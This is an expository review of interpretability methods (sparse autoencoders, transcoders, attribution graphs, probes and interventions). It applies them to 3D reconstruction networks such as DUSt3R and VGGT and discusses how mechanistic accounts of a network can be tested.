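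Unlike a probe, an autoencoder doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand what to look for. A person or another program names the features afterwards, usually from the images that activate each one most. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that this method can fail for features not tied to a place in the image. Attention moves information between patches, so a feature may be active on a patch of sky because of something elsewhere in the picture.

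*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) analysed the features of DINO, a vision transformer, and compared which ones different tasks use. Separating objects from the background relied on boundary features, while estimating depth relied on three families of single-image depth cues. The analysis complements the probe results for depth cues because it started from learned features rather than a list of cues.

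### From features to a graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not the calculation that leads from one point to the next. Transcoders are a variant that imitates part of the calculation itself. Besides attention, each transformer layer contains an MLP, a small network that processes every patch separately. A transcoder receives the MLP's input x and learns to reproduce its output:

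‖TC(x) − MLP(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Each transcoder feature has two patterns. The encoder pattern e is what activates it, and the decoder pattern d is what it adds to the MLP's output. Skip connections carry this output to later layers, so a feature i can directly affect a later feature j. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to cell biology, writes this effect as

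contribution of i to j = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation zᵢ depends on the input, but the number in brackets is the same for every input. If this number is 0.5 for the link from "wheel" to "car", an activation of 3 adds 1.5 to the sum that determines the car feature, and an activation of 1 adds 0.5. Transcoders therefore let researchers read weights again, but between learned features instead of polysemantic units.

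Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used such links to build attribution graphs for language models. They first train transcoders for the whole network. Then they run the network on one input and hold the attention weights fixed at the values they take there, along with the factors that rescale activations between layers. For each pair of an earlier active feature s and a later one t, they compute

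A(s → t) = activation of s × slope of t's sum with respect to s

and draw an arrow of that strength. The graph also contains error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The arrows into a feature add up to the sum that the feature receives before its threshold.

For example, the language model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". A heatmap of the words might highlight "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The attribution graph also shows that each of these words activates features for writing its first letter, and that those features lead to "DAG".

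The full graphs can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

An arrow's strength is an activation multiplied by a slope, the same formula as gradient times input, but applied to internal features instead of pixels. It therefore has a familiar limitation. Suppose a "dog" feature receives an ear signal and a tail signal, each equal to 1 when the part is visible. Its rule might be

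"and": ReLU(ear + tail − 1.5)

"or": ReLU(ear + tail − 0.5)

When both parts are visible, both rules are active and their graphs have the same two arrows, each with a strength of 1. The rules differ only in the constant, but here the researcher can look up the constant or switch off the ear feature to see whether the dog feature stays active.

The graph describes the transcoders' version of the calculation, which may differ from the network's own. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with their best transcoder, the most likely next word or part of a word stayed the same for 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts with very predictable answers. For a single input, the error nodes make the two versions produce exactly the same output, but the versions could still compute it by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues therefore altered individual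 features in the original model and checked whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. They generally did, though the size or pattern of the effects sometimes differed from the prediction.

Because the graph holds attention fixed, it shows what information moved from one place to another but not why attention moved it. For networks that match points between photographs, the choice of where to attend may be the most important step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to show which features interact to produce the attention weights, again in language models.

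### Attribution graphs for vision models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained transcoders for Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that takes images and text, and human experts derived circuits from the resulting graphs.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise abstract ideas in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face and fire. The transcoders had 49,152 features per layer, with at most 1,024 active at once. The CLIP analysis used three sets of 1,000 icons: pictures without the written label, icons consisting mainly of the written label, and mixtures of the two. CLIP's first choice of label was correct for 74.3% of the icons.

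They traced each label back through the graph much as layer-wise relevance propagation does. They gave the label a credit of 1 and divided it among the contributing features in proportion to their contributions. In CLIP, features for colours and simple shapes received most of the credit, but the share of features for objects, text and abstract ideas grew gradually in later layers. Icons consisting mainly of text also had a distinct path from simple shapes to text features.

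To test whether these paths matter, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the features on the strongest ones. At one of the higher noise levels, noise on the paths that carry half the credit reduced the probability of the correct label about sevenfold. The same noise on a matched random selection had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. They also asked people to judge 300 links between a highly credited feature and a label. Among the links on which a majority agreed, 74.6% had a recognisable relation specific to that label, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired features with the wrong labels.

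This is good evidence that the method finds features CLIP relies on, but weaker evidence of how CLIP combines them. Ding and colleagues average each feature's activation over all patches, so their graphs could not represent a spatial rule such as "windows above wheels". They also trace only positive contributions, which leaves out inhibition like that which separates left-facing from right-facing dog heads in InceptionV1. Another limitation, which they acknowledge, is that icons are much simpler than photographs.

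*DifFRACT* (2026) built attribution graphs for image generators, including two versions of FLUX.1 and SD3.5-medium. As an image takes shape, each step depends less on the written prompt and more on the image itself. The graphs also helped choose which features to alter to change the colour a generator tends to give an object. This worked better than choosing features that were active together, and it damaged fewer objects. But in SD3.5-medium, altering the chosen features still destroyed a third of the objects, so the graph had not isolated colour from the other properties needed to generate them.

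### Sparse features and continuous geometry

Stary and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are hard to apply to multi-view networks because the autoencoders are designed to separate discrete concepts, not to recover spatial geometry. Distance, for example, varies continuously, unlike the presence of a wheel in a picture.

An autoencoder might represent a continuous quantity such as distance with one feature whose activation rises with distance, or with many features that are each active over a limited range, such as around 15 m or around 20 m. At 19.4 m, the second kind of autoencoder might activate both of these features to different degrees. In an attribution graph built from its features, the rule for two side-by-side cameras, Z = fB/d, would appear as a long list of arrows from ranges of disparity to ranges of distance, and someone would have to recognise from that list that the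 network is dividing.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of fragmentation in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model's activations for years, temperatures, colours and days of the week lie on smooth curves and surfaces. In principle, a small, fixed group of features could describe each shape. But the five types of sparse autoencoder the researchers trained spread each shape over many more features than it has dimensions, and the features partly duplicated each other. Some of the features for years followed the last digit and became active every ten years, while others followed the decade.

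The features together still preserve the geometry, since they reconstruct the activations well. But no single feature reveals it, and changing only one can push the activations off the curve into a state the network never normally produces. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also explains why repeated training runs often find different features, since there are many ways to divide the same curve. They could put some of the pieces back together by checking which features tend to be active together and which exclude one another, but they describe this as an unreliable workaround.

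These results support the objection, though they come from a language model and artificial data. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2025) gives evidence against the objection. It describes itself as the first work to train a sparse autoencoder on a network for 3D data. It studied Dora-VAE, which compresses and reconstructs 3D models of objects, by making 848,000 separate changes to features across 53,000 objects. It describes the features as discrete states, even though the positions of points in space are continuous. The method can therefore find structure in a 3D network, but Dora-VAE receives the object's shape as input and doesn't have to infer it by matching photographs.

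*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that a concept in DINO corresponds to a region of activation space rather than a single direction. If so, a feature with one fixed pattern is a poor fit even for some ordinary visual concepts. Stary and colleagues avoid this problem by probing for pointmaps, which are continuous. But a probe finds only the quantity it was trained to find, so it can miss representations that researchers didn't think to look for.

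## How do DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3 reconstruct a scene from several views?

DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3 are transformers that take photographs of a scene and estimate its 3D shape. Classical software does this in stages. It finds matching points between the photographs, uses them to calculate the cameras' positions and orientations, computes the 3D position of each point, and then adjusts all the results together. Nobody programmed these stages into the networks. Two studies used probes and interventions to examine whether the networks perform similar steps internally. They provide good evidence that the networks depend on matching points between photographs, but they don't show how the networks calculate a reconstruction from those matches.

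### The three networks

DUSt3R takes two photographs. An encoder processes each one separately, and then two decoders, one per photograph, exchange information. Each decoder has 12 blocks, and each block has three layers:

- Self-attention lets patches draw on other patches of the same photograph.
- Cross-attention lets them draw on patches of the other photograph.
- An MLP processes every patch separately.

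DUSt3R outputs a pointmap for each photograph, and both pointmaps use the first camera's coordinates. If p₂ is a point's position relative to the second camera, its position relative to the first is

p₁ = R p₂ + t

where R is the second camera's orientation and t is its position, both relative to the first camera. Together, R and t are the camera's pose. For example, suppose two cameras stand side by side, 0.54 m apart. A point 1 m to the right of the left camera and 19.4 m ahead is only 0.46 m to the right of the right camera. DUSt3R should still place it at (1, 0, 19.4) in both pointmaps, apart from an overall scale. The first pointmap therefore requires only the depth and the camera's internal properties, such as its focal length, while the second also requires the pose.

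VGGT can take many photographs at once. According to *Diversity-aware View Partitioning for Scalable VGGT* (2026), DINOv2 first processes the patches of each photograph, and VGGT then alternates its 24 global attention layers with layers that work within each photograph. Each photograph also has a camera token, an extra unit that the layers update step by step (*BlazeVGGT*, 2026). A final part of the network converts this token into nine numbers that describe the camera, and other parts produce depth maps and pointmaps.

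Depth Anything 3 outputs a depth map and a ray map, which describes the line of sight through each pixel. Following that line for the estimated distance gives the 3D point. Bratulić and colleagues examined a version with eight global attention layers, the first of which is layer 9. Before that layer, the network processes each photograph separately.

### How DUSt3R's estimate changes from layer to layer

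Stary and colleagues trained the single-patch probes from the previous section to read pointmaps after every layer of DUSt3R's decoders. They took the activations after each skip connection, which gave clearer pointmaps than the layers' separate outputs. They used a version of DUSt3R that divides each image into 14 by 14 patches, and measured errors on 1,000 pairs of rendered views from scenes the probes had not been trained on.

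The probes recovered a good estimate of the first view's shape before the decoders had run. Since the encoder processes each photograph separately, it must have estimated this shape from a single image. It may use cues such as an object's height in the picture, but the study doesn't identify which cues it uses.

The second view's shape starts in the wrong place, and the decoder gradually corrects it. With two largely overlapping photographs of a hydrant, the orientation was correct after the first block, and later blocks corrected the scale and position. With similar chairs photographed from nearly opposite sides, the correct pose appeared only after several blocks. Other examples took one to six rounds of cross-attention and self-attention. The reconstruction of a tree stump seen from opposite sides failed. Stary and colleagues suspect that the network chose a wrong arrangement early and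 could not correct it.

Cross-attention mostly moves patches of the second view that show something also visible in the first, shifting them towards particular patches of the first view. The other patches stay in place, which distorts the second view's shape. Self-attention then moves these patches too, which restores the shape.

In a simplified example, three points A, B and C lie on a straight line, with true positions at 10, 12 and 14 m. Only A and B are visible in both photographs. To measure the error in shape, we first shift all three estimated positions by the same amount to fit the true positions as closely as possible.

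| | A | B | C | Average error in position | Average error in shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cross-attention | 9 m | 11 m | 13 m | 1 m | 0 m |
| After cross-attention | 10 m | 12 m | 13 m | 0.33 m | 0.44 m |
| After self-attention | 10 m | 12 m | 14 m | 0 m | 0 m |

Cross-attention improves the positions in this example but makes the shape worse. Stary and colleagues measured shape in a similar way, by rotating and shifting the second view's pointmap to fit the true one before calculating the error. Averaged over the test pairs, the self-attention layers reduced this error by 94% of its value at the start of the decoder, while the cross-attention layers increased it by 11% and the MLP layers by 7%. The measure ignores whether the second view is in the right place, so the increase doesn't mean that cross-attention is harmful.

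Some of these changes may come from the five-layer probes. Stary and colleagues trained a separate probe for each place in the decoder, so two successive pointmaps could differ partly because their probes differ. But each probe receives only one patch, so it is unlikely to have computed the second view's position by itself.

### Matching heads in DUSt3R

In the first decoder block, 5 of the 12 cross-attention heads link patches to their likely matches in the other photograph. When a patch has no visible match, these heads tend to link it to a particular patch that many other patches are also linked to. Two other heads appear to search along rows and columns.

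Early matches often link parts that only look alike. In the photographs of chairs, heads in early blocks don't distinguish between armrests, while heads in later blocks link the same armrest in both views. Stary and colleagues measured this improvement by taking the patch with the highest attention weight as the match. They counted it as correct if it was less than 16 pixels (the width of one patch) from the true match. The share of correct matches rose from 40% at the start of the decoder to over 60% after six blocks. A patch chosen at random would be correct less than 3% of the time.

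These percentages come from the best head in each layer, so they don't describe the average matching head. Still, the improvement suggests that DUSt3R differs from classical software that finds all its matches before calculating any 3D positions. In DUSt3R, matches and shape improve together, so a better estimate of the shape may help the network correct its matches. The study doesn't show this, because the researchers did not alter either one and measure the effect on the other.

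### Finding the camera geometry in all three networks

Bratulić and colleagues (December 2025, revised 2026) trained a probe at every layer of DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3 to look for the fundamental matrix F. For each point in one photograph, F gives the line in the other photograph on which its match must lie. For VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the probe received the camera tokens. DUSt3R has no camera tokens, so its probe received the average of the activations after each decoder block.

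They measured a probe's error with the Sampson distance, which estimates how far a pair of matching points is from satisfying the probe's matrix:

d = (x₂ᵀ F x₁)² / (a₁² + b₁² + a₂² + b₂²)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the first two numbers in F x₁, and a₂ and b₂ are the first two numbers in Fᵀ x₂. With side-by-side cameras, matching points should lie in the same row. If they are two rows apart, d = 2² / (1 + 1) = 2. Its square root, 1.4 pixels, is the combined distance if each point moves one row towards the other.

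The probes recovered F from all three networks, on computer-generated objects and on real photographs. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the error fell sharply around layers 12 to 14 and kept falling after that. In DUSt3R, the error was already low in the early decoder blocks and rose slightly towards the end. Simpler probes that compute only a weighted sum had larger errors but showed the same pattern, so the two-layer probes were probably not creating it.

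In the middle layers, the matrices also nearly met a constraint that Bratulić and colleagues had not imposed on the probes. All epipolar lines in a photograph pass through one point, which requires the smallest of the matrix's three singular values to be zero. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions.) The smallest value was about 0.00025 times the largest. This is a useful check, although training a probe to fit many correct matches already pushes it towards such a matrix.

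VGGT learned to output each camera's pose and focal length, and F follows from these by a fixed formula, so finding F in its last layers isn't surprising. F becomes readable only halfway through the network, which is more informative because VGGT can combine information across photographs from the first global attention layer. In Depth Anything 3, F becomes readable just after global attention begins, so the timing there may simply reflect where the design places global attention.

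Bratulić and colleagues then looked for heads that link matching patches. In VGGT, strong matching begins around layer 10, shortly before the sharp improvement in F. The same heads match patches in both directions between two photographs, and between every pair in a set of three. In DUSt3R, different heads are active in each direction, probably because its two decoders have separate weights. Small, large and giant versions of Depth Anything 3 all match mainly in their middle layers.

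### Switching off the matching heads

To test whether these heads matter, Bratulić and colleagues set parts of their attention maps to zero. They used four versions, from the broadest to the most specific:

| Intervention | Attention weights set to zero |
|---|---|
| Whole head | All weights in the head |
| Image map | Weights from a patch to the whole of the other photograph |
| Block | Weights from a patch to its match and the surrounding patches |
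| Patch | Weights from a patch to its exact match |

They calculated F from the altered network's estimated camera poses and measured how well it fitted the true matches. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, disrupting strong matching heads in the middle layers made the errors so large that the estimates were useless. In VGGT, disabling just four heads in a single layer, about 1% of the network's 384 global attention heads, substantially worsened the estimates. Interventions in randomly chosen early or late layers had no significant effect. DUSt3R was most sensitive in its early decoder layers, where its matching heads already work well.

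Disabling any heads in the middle layers might have been just as harmful, and the comparison with early and late layers doesn't rule this out. The narrower interventions help address this because they remove only the connections between matching areas. They also damaged the geometry, though less severely. When Bratulić and colleagues removed only the exact matches, the network could still get some of the information from neighbouring patches, and for some heads the damage may be small.

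The results for DUSt3R are harder to interpret. It doesn't output camera poses directly, so the researchers calculated them from its pointmaps. In the two broadest interventions, 72% of cases gave an invalid pose. The reported errors cover only the remaining 28%, which were probably the less damaged cases. The invalid poses are evidence that the interventions did serious damage, but they don't show whether matching failed or the altered activations disrupted the network in some other way.

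Bratulić and colleagues conclude that the heads have a causal role, with the caveat mentioned earlier that matching may not be all they do.

### Does DUSt3R use a global camera pose?

The two studies seem to disagree about DUSt3R. Bratulić and colleagues can recover F from its activations, and F depends on the relative camera pose. But Stary and colleagues conclude that DUSt3R probably doesn't use one global pose estimate shared by all patches.

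Both could be right, because a probe can recover a pose that the network doesn't store in one place. Suppose that three patches in the side-by-side example contain estimates of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.57 m for the distance between the cameras. Their average is the correct 0.54 m. A probe that receives this average can read the correct distance, although no patch contains it and the network never forces the patches to agree. The probe for DUSt3R did receive an average over patches.

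Stary and colleagues base their conclusion partly on the attention knockout from the previous section, where blocking a few patches in the second decoder block hardly changed the result. This is evidence against one mechanism, in which self-attention restores the second view's shape by distributing a single pose from those patches.

But the test used the hydrant photographs, for which the first block had already found the right orientation. If the pose had already reached all the patches, blocking its source in the second block would have little effect. Some cross-attention heads also draw on a patch of this kind, and the intervention did not block them. DUSt3R could therefore still use a global pose that reaches the patches in another way.

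A more direct test would change the pose information that the probe reads from DUSt3R's activations and check whether the second view's points rotate or move to match. Neither study reports doing this. Unlike DUSt3R, VGGT has to output a pose for each camera, but this doesn't show whether it also uses that pose to calculate the 3D points.

### Learned priors and geometry

A network can reconstruct a scene by applying geometry to matching points or by relying on learned priors, which are patterns common to the scenes it was trained on. Bratulić and colleagues changed the input images to see how much VGGT relies on these priors.

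In the earlier experiment with covered patches, about half the matching heads kept working, and the estimated camera geometry got only slightly worse. Two comparison methods that found matches with separate software and calculated F from them with the eight-point algorithm were clearly less accurate on the covered images. Bratulić and colleagues suggest that VGGT's ability to fill in missing content may come from DINOv2, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

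However, the cameras in this experiment were only 10° to 25° apart, so matching points were often in similar places in both images. This makes it more plausible that some heads relied on a patch's position or surroundings instead.

Another experiment used identical objects, such as bottles or vases, arranged in a ring. With uneven lighting, the shadows showed which side was which, and VGGT could use them, while the comparison methods failed to find reliable matches. With symmetrical lighting, nothing distinguished one arrangement from another, and all the methods failed, including VGGT. Learned priors can help the network use faint clues, but they can't supply information missing from the images.

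VGGT also worked well under many changes in lighting and focal length. It failed more often when only one photograph had rainbow lighting, neon lighting, or light from above that removed the shadows. It did well when both photographs had the same unusual lighting, so the difference between the images was a bigger problem than the unfamiliar colours. When the cameras were close together and side by side, the classical methods failed more often than VGGT but had a lower median error when they succeeded.

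A network can use single-image cues and matches between views for different parts of its answer. In DUSt3R, the encoder estimates the first view's shape from a single image, while the decoder uses matches to help place the second view. *BA-T* (2026) reports evidence for this division in a two-view network that repeatedly refines its estimate. Removing the network's correspondence matching mainly harmed the relative camera pose and left the shape of each view largely unchanged. DUSt3R and VGGT may not divide the work in the same way, because they have no explicit matching step.

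Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested what VGGT can do beyond its single-image encoder. Each trial had two images of the same object from different viewpoints and one image of a different object, and the task was to pick out the different object. On a scale where chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, VGGT scored 83.0%, people scored 78.9%, and DINOv2 scored 28.5%.

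This suggests that VGGT's later layers add a lot of information about 3D shape. However, some of the gap could come from how Bonnen and colleagues tested the two models. For DINOv2, they measured how similar the images' activations were, while for VGGT they used the confidence it outputs with its depth estimates.

### Later tests of VGGT's layers

Several studies from 2026 confirm that VGGT's middle layers are especially important. You, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeVGGT*, shuffled the keys of all patches in one global attention layer at a time. This sends attention to the wrong places without removing any of the information there. They measured the effect as

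effect = size of the change in the output / size of the original output

Shuffling in layers 1 to 10 had no measurable effect on the depth or camera outputs. The effects were strongest in layers 11 to 18, peaking around layer 14 for depth and layer 15 for the camera. This fits Bratulić and colleagues' results well, and the methods differ enough for the agreement to be meaningful.

Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) found another change in the middle layers in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* They used 903 difficult pairs of photographs, such as a gate seen from the air and from the ground. For 35% of the pairs, VGGT's camera estimates were so wrong that the typical annotated point was more than 50 pixels from its epipolar line. They trained a probe to distinguish these failures from the other pairs and tested it on image categories it had not seen.

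Given one failed pair and one other pair, the probe gave the failed pair the higher failure score 93.5% of the time, while VGGT's pointmap confidence ranked them correctly 79.7% of the time. The probe's accuracy stayed between 63% and 66% through block 10, then rose to 81% after block 12 and 93% after block 15. A similar rise occurred in the middle of π³, a related network. The middle layers therefore produce information about whether the two views fit together, although VGGT doesn't output it.

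| Finding in VGGT | Layers or blocks |
|---|---|
| Many heads link matching patches (Bratulić and colleagues) | 10–16 |
| F becomes much easier to read (Bratulić and colleagues) | 12–14 |
| Shuffling keys has its strongest effects (You and colleagues) | 11–18 |
| Failures become much easier to detect (Srinivasan and Nordström) | 12–15 |

Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, tested the 3,018 networks made by removing every possible run of consecutive layers from VGGT, π³ and VGGT's successor, VGGT-Ω. They could remove many early layers and fewer late ones with little loss of accuracy, but removing the layers in between reduced accuracy much more. After fitting simple corrections on 100 scenes, they could remove up to 44% of the layers and stay close to the full networks' accuracy.

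If VGGT works well without many of its early layers, the rough matches they make between look-alike parts may not be a necessary step. DINOv2 may already provide enough information about which parts look alike. Later blocks in DUSt3R seem to refine rough matches, but VGGT's middle layers may not depend on them.

The role of the late layers is less clear. Bratulić and colleagues found that disrupting a few heads in late layers did little harm, and You and colleagues found only weak effects when they shuffled one late layer at a time. But when the latter group skipped global attention in all of layers 19 to 24, the scene's shape remained accurate while the camera poses collapsed. Testing one layer at a time can miss such an effect if another layer can compensate. The shuffling also left the camera tokens' keys unchanged, so those tokens could still exchange information.

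Zhang and colleagues' results don't entirely agree with this, because removing late layers affected the camera's path slightly less than the scene's shape. They removed whole layers, including those that work within each photograph, while You and colleagues skipped only the exchange between photographs. It is therefore still unclear from these two studies how VGGT's late layers are divided between pose and shape.

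You et al. also report that attention in late layers no longer clearly follows matching points. However, their measure counts attention as matching only if it falls within two patches of the same position in the other image. This works for similar viewpoints but would miss many correct matches after a large camera movement. This limitation may help explain why *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* could use layer 22 to find matching places.

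*Analyzing the Mechanism of Attention Collapse in VGGT from a Dynamics Perspective* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for why attention becomes nearly uniform in late layers when VGGT processes hundreds of images. However, the derivation leaves out skip connections, which preserve earlier information and can prevent patches from becoming alike, so it is weak evidence about why attention becomes nearly uniform in the real network.

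*Déjà View* (2026) also gives some indirect support to the idea that reconstruction works by repeated correction. It introduces a network that applies the same computation many times and reports that this network matches the quality of deeper networks with far fewer weights. This shows that repeated correction can solve the task, but VGGT has different weights in each layer and need not repeat the same calculation.

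### Steps that remain undescribed

The studies identify where some of the work takes place, but several steps of the calculation are still unknown:

- **Finding a match.** A head compares a query with a key, but nobody has shown what these contain in a matching head. They could represent the patch's appearance, its position in the image, its estimated 3D position or a combination. Nordström and colleagues (2026), in *RoMa-Ω*, achieved state-of-the-art image matching with activations from networks of this kind. The activations clearly contain enough information for accurate matching, but this doesn't show which part of it the heads use.

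- **Using a match.** Once a head has linked two patches, it moves information between them. The studies don't show whether this includes the matching patch's image position, its 3D position or something else. They also don't show how DUSt3R converts it into a shift of the second view's points.

- **Calculating the camera pose.** VGGT's camera token could combine matches in a calculation similar to the eight-point algorithm, improve an initial guess step by step, or recognise a familiar arrangement of matches. Disabling the matching heads would disrupt all of these methods.

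- **Restoring the second view's shape.** Self-attention in DUSt3R moves the patches that cross-attention left behind. It might preserve their distances from nearby patches, or it might apply one common movement to the whole view. The probes show the result of this step, not the rule.

- **Resolving conflicting evidence.** VGGT's activations indicate when the views don't fit together, but the network may not use this information to correct its answer. *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers* (2025) uses VGGT's attention and activations to identify unrelated photographs. Neither of the two main studies explains how the network comes to treat such photographs differently.

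- **Combining single-image depth with matches.** If a familiar object's apparent size suggests one distance and its matching points suggest another, the network has to produce a single answer. Researchers have not yet measured how it weighs the two, or whether the balance changes when matches are unreliable.

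## How can an account of a network's computation be tested, and how complete are such accounts?

The studies of DUSt3R and VGGT leave several steps undescribed, and researchers would need to check any description proposed for them. A description of a computation is easier to check than a heatmap because it predicts what should happen when someone changes part of the network.

### Four tests

Suppose a classifier contains a unit like the car detector in InceptionV1. Someone claims that it responds to windows above wheels, and that the network uses it to recognise cars. Researchers can test this claim in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

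1. Fit: the unit should be active on photographs of cars and inactive on other photographs.
2. Removal: if we replace the unit's activation with its average, the "car" score for a photograph of a car should fall.
3. Alteration: if we take the activations the unit receives from a photograph of a car and swap the upper half with the lower half, the wheels are above the windows. The unit should become inactive and the "car" score should fall.
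4. New inputs: if we show the network a house with bicycles parked under its windows, the unit should become active and raise the "car" score.

The fit test is weak because ordinary photographs rarely show wheels above windows or bicycles directly below them. The claim could therefore pass this test and still be wrong in several ways:

| What the unit really does | Test that exposes the error |
|---|---|
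| It responds to windows above wheels, but the network doesn't use it | Removal |
| It responds to windows and wheels in any arrangement | Alteration |
| It responds to windows above car wheels, but not bicycle wheels | New inputs |

If the house with bicycles does raise the "car" score, the claim has correctly predicted a mistake. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) hold that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong.

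### Are the parts named correctly?

The car detector's description is only as accurate as the unit names "window" and "wheel". One way to name a unit is feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. A person then looks at the image and decides what it shows.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) questioned how reliable these images are. To see how they can mislead, suppose someone builds a unit that computes

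activation = s × wheel signal + (1 − s) × flower signal

where s is 1 for ordinary photographs and 0 for everything else. On photographs, the unit detects wheels. But feature visualisation usually starts from random noise, where s is 0, so the program would produce a picture of flowers. Nobody puts such a switch into an ordinary network on purpose, but generated images are unlike the photographs it learned from. A unit may respond to them for reasons that don't matter on photographs.

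Generated images are therefore better for suggesting names than for confirming them. Real images can mislead too. If the photographs that most strongly activate a wheel detector all show cars, we can't tell from them whether it also responds to bicycle wheels.

### Several accounts of the same network

Networks that compute different things can share a heatmap. Mechanistic accounts have a related problem, because several of them can fit one network. A small example is a network for XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two internal units, a = 2x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ + 2x₂, and computes

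s = (a + b) / 3

output = s − 2 × ReLU(s − 1)

| x₁, x₂ | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

We could say that a detects "at least one input is 1", since it is above 0.5 in exactly those cases, and that b detects "both inputs are 1", since it is above 2.5 only then. The network would then output 1 when a's condition holds and b's doesn't. But the two descriptions would fit the table equally well if we exchanged them.

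Activation patching shows that both accounts are wrong. If we run the network on (1, 1) and copy a from the run on (0, 0), we get a = 0 and b = 3, so the output is 1. If a meant "at least one", the output would be 0. Swapping the descriptions of a and b gives the right prediction here but the wrong one if we copy b instead.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They explained this network in two ways.

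They first searched for circuits by running every possible part of the network by itself, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed which ways of interpreting its units as logical operations, such as "and" or "or", were consistent with the activations. There were 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They copied activations between runs and measured how often the network's output matched the algorithm's prediction, a score called interchange intervention accuracy. In total, 159 mappings between steps and units had a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm. Even a perfect score therefore didn't show which algorithm the network used.

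The number of accounts grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Training one network to compute several logical operations reduced the number of accounts, but only up to about four operations.

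These networks are tiny compared with VGGT, and larger ones may leave less room for ambiguity because they must do many things at once. In a somewhat more realistic test, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers were again only three units wide, so this is weak evidence about large networks. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large networks should show why.

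This ambiguity matters less than the heatmap's to someone who only wants to predict outputs. Two networks with the same heatmap can react differently when a fence hides a dog's tail, whereas all 85 circuits give the right answer for XOR. But someone who wants to edit the network needs to know which units do what. Méloux and colleagues accept that several accounts may be good enough if each allows accurate prediction and control. They compare this with classical mechanics, which has two mathematical formulations that assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions. They also consider preferring the simplest account, but in their experiments this still left more than one.

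Different accounts need not conflict, since they may describe a network at different levels of detail. Barez and colleagues cite 1990s research that described networks for reading sentences as machines that move between a limited number of states. A circuit description of the same network could also be correct. Méloux and colleagues tried to count only accounts that conflict over the algorithm or where in the network it takes place.

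### When the mapping does the work

Networks often spread one step of a calculation over several units. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, two units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both units are zero if the inputs are equal, and one is positive otherwise, so determining whether the inputs are equal requires both units.

Researchers therefore often use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations h into new variables. One of these variables should behave like a step in the proposed algorithm. To test this, they run the network on two inputs, copy the variable from one run to the other, and convert the result back into activations:

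new h = φ⁻¹(φ(h from input 1), with one variable copied from φ(h from input 2))

The network then finishes its calculation from the new activations. If its output matches the algorithm's prediction for many pairs of inputs, this is supposed to show that the network uses the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this conclusion doesn't follow if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because any network that solves a task can then perfectly match any algorithm that solves it. The proof assumes that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that suitable activations in each layer can produce every possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

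The reason is that when activations contain the whole input, a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's answer from them and then produce activations that make the network give that answer. The map is then running the algorithm, and the network may be doing something else.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also found this problem in practice, using language models that had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. With a complicated map, it perfectly matched even models with random weights, which can't do the task. This is a warning sign for the same reason as a heatmap that doesn't change when someone randomises the weights.

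The map no longer matched the network when tested on sentences containing names that were not in its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for the given inputs, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples. For one algorithm in another task, even the complicated maps matched the network only about half the time.

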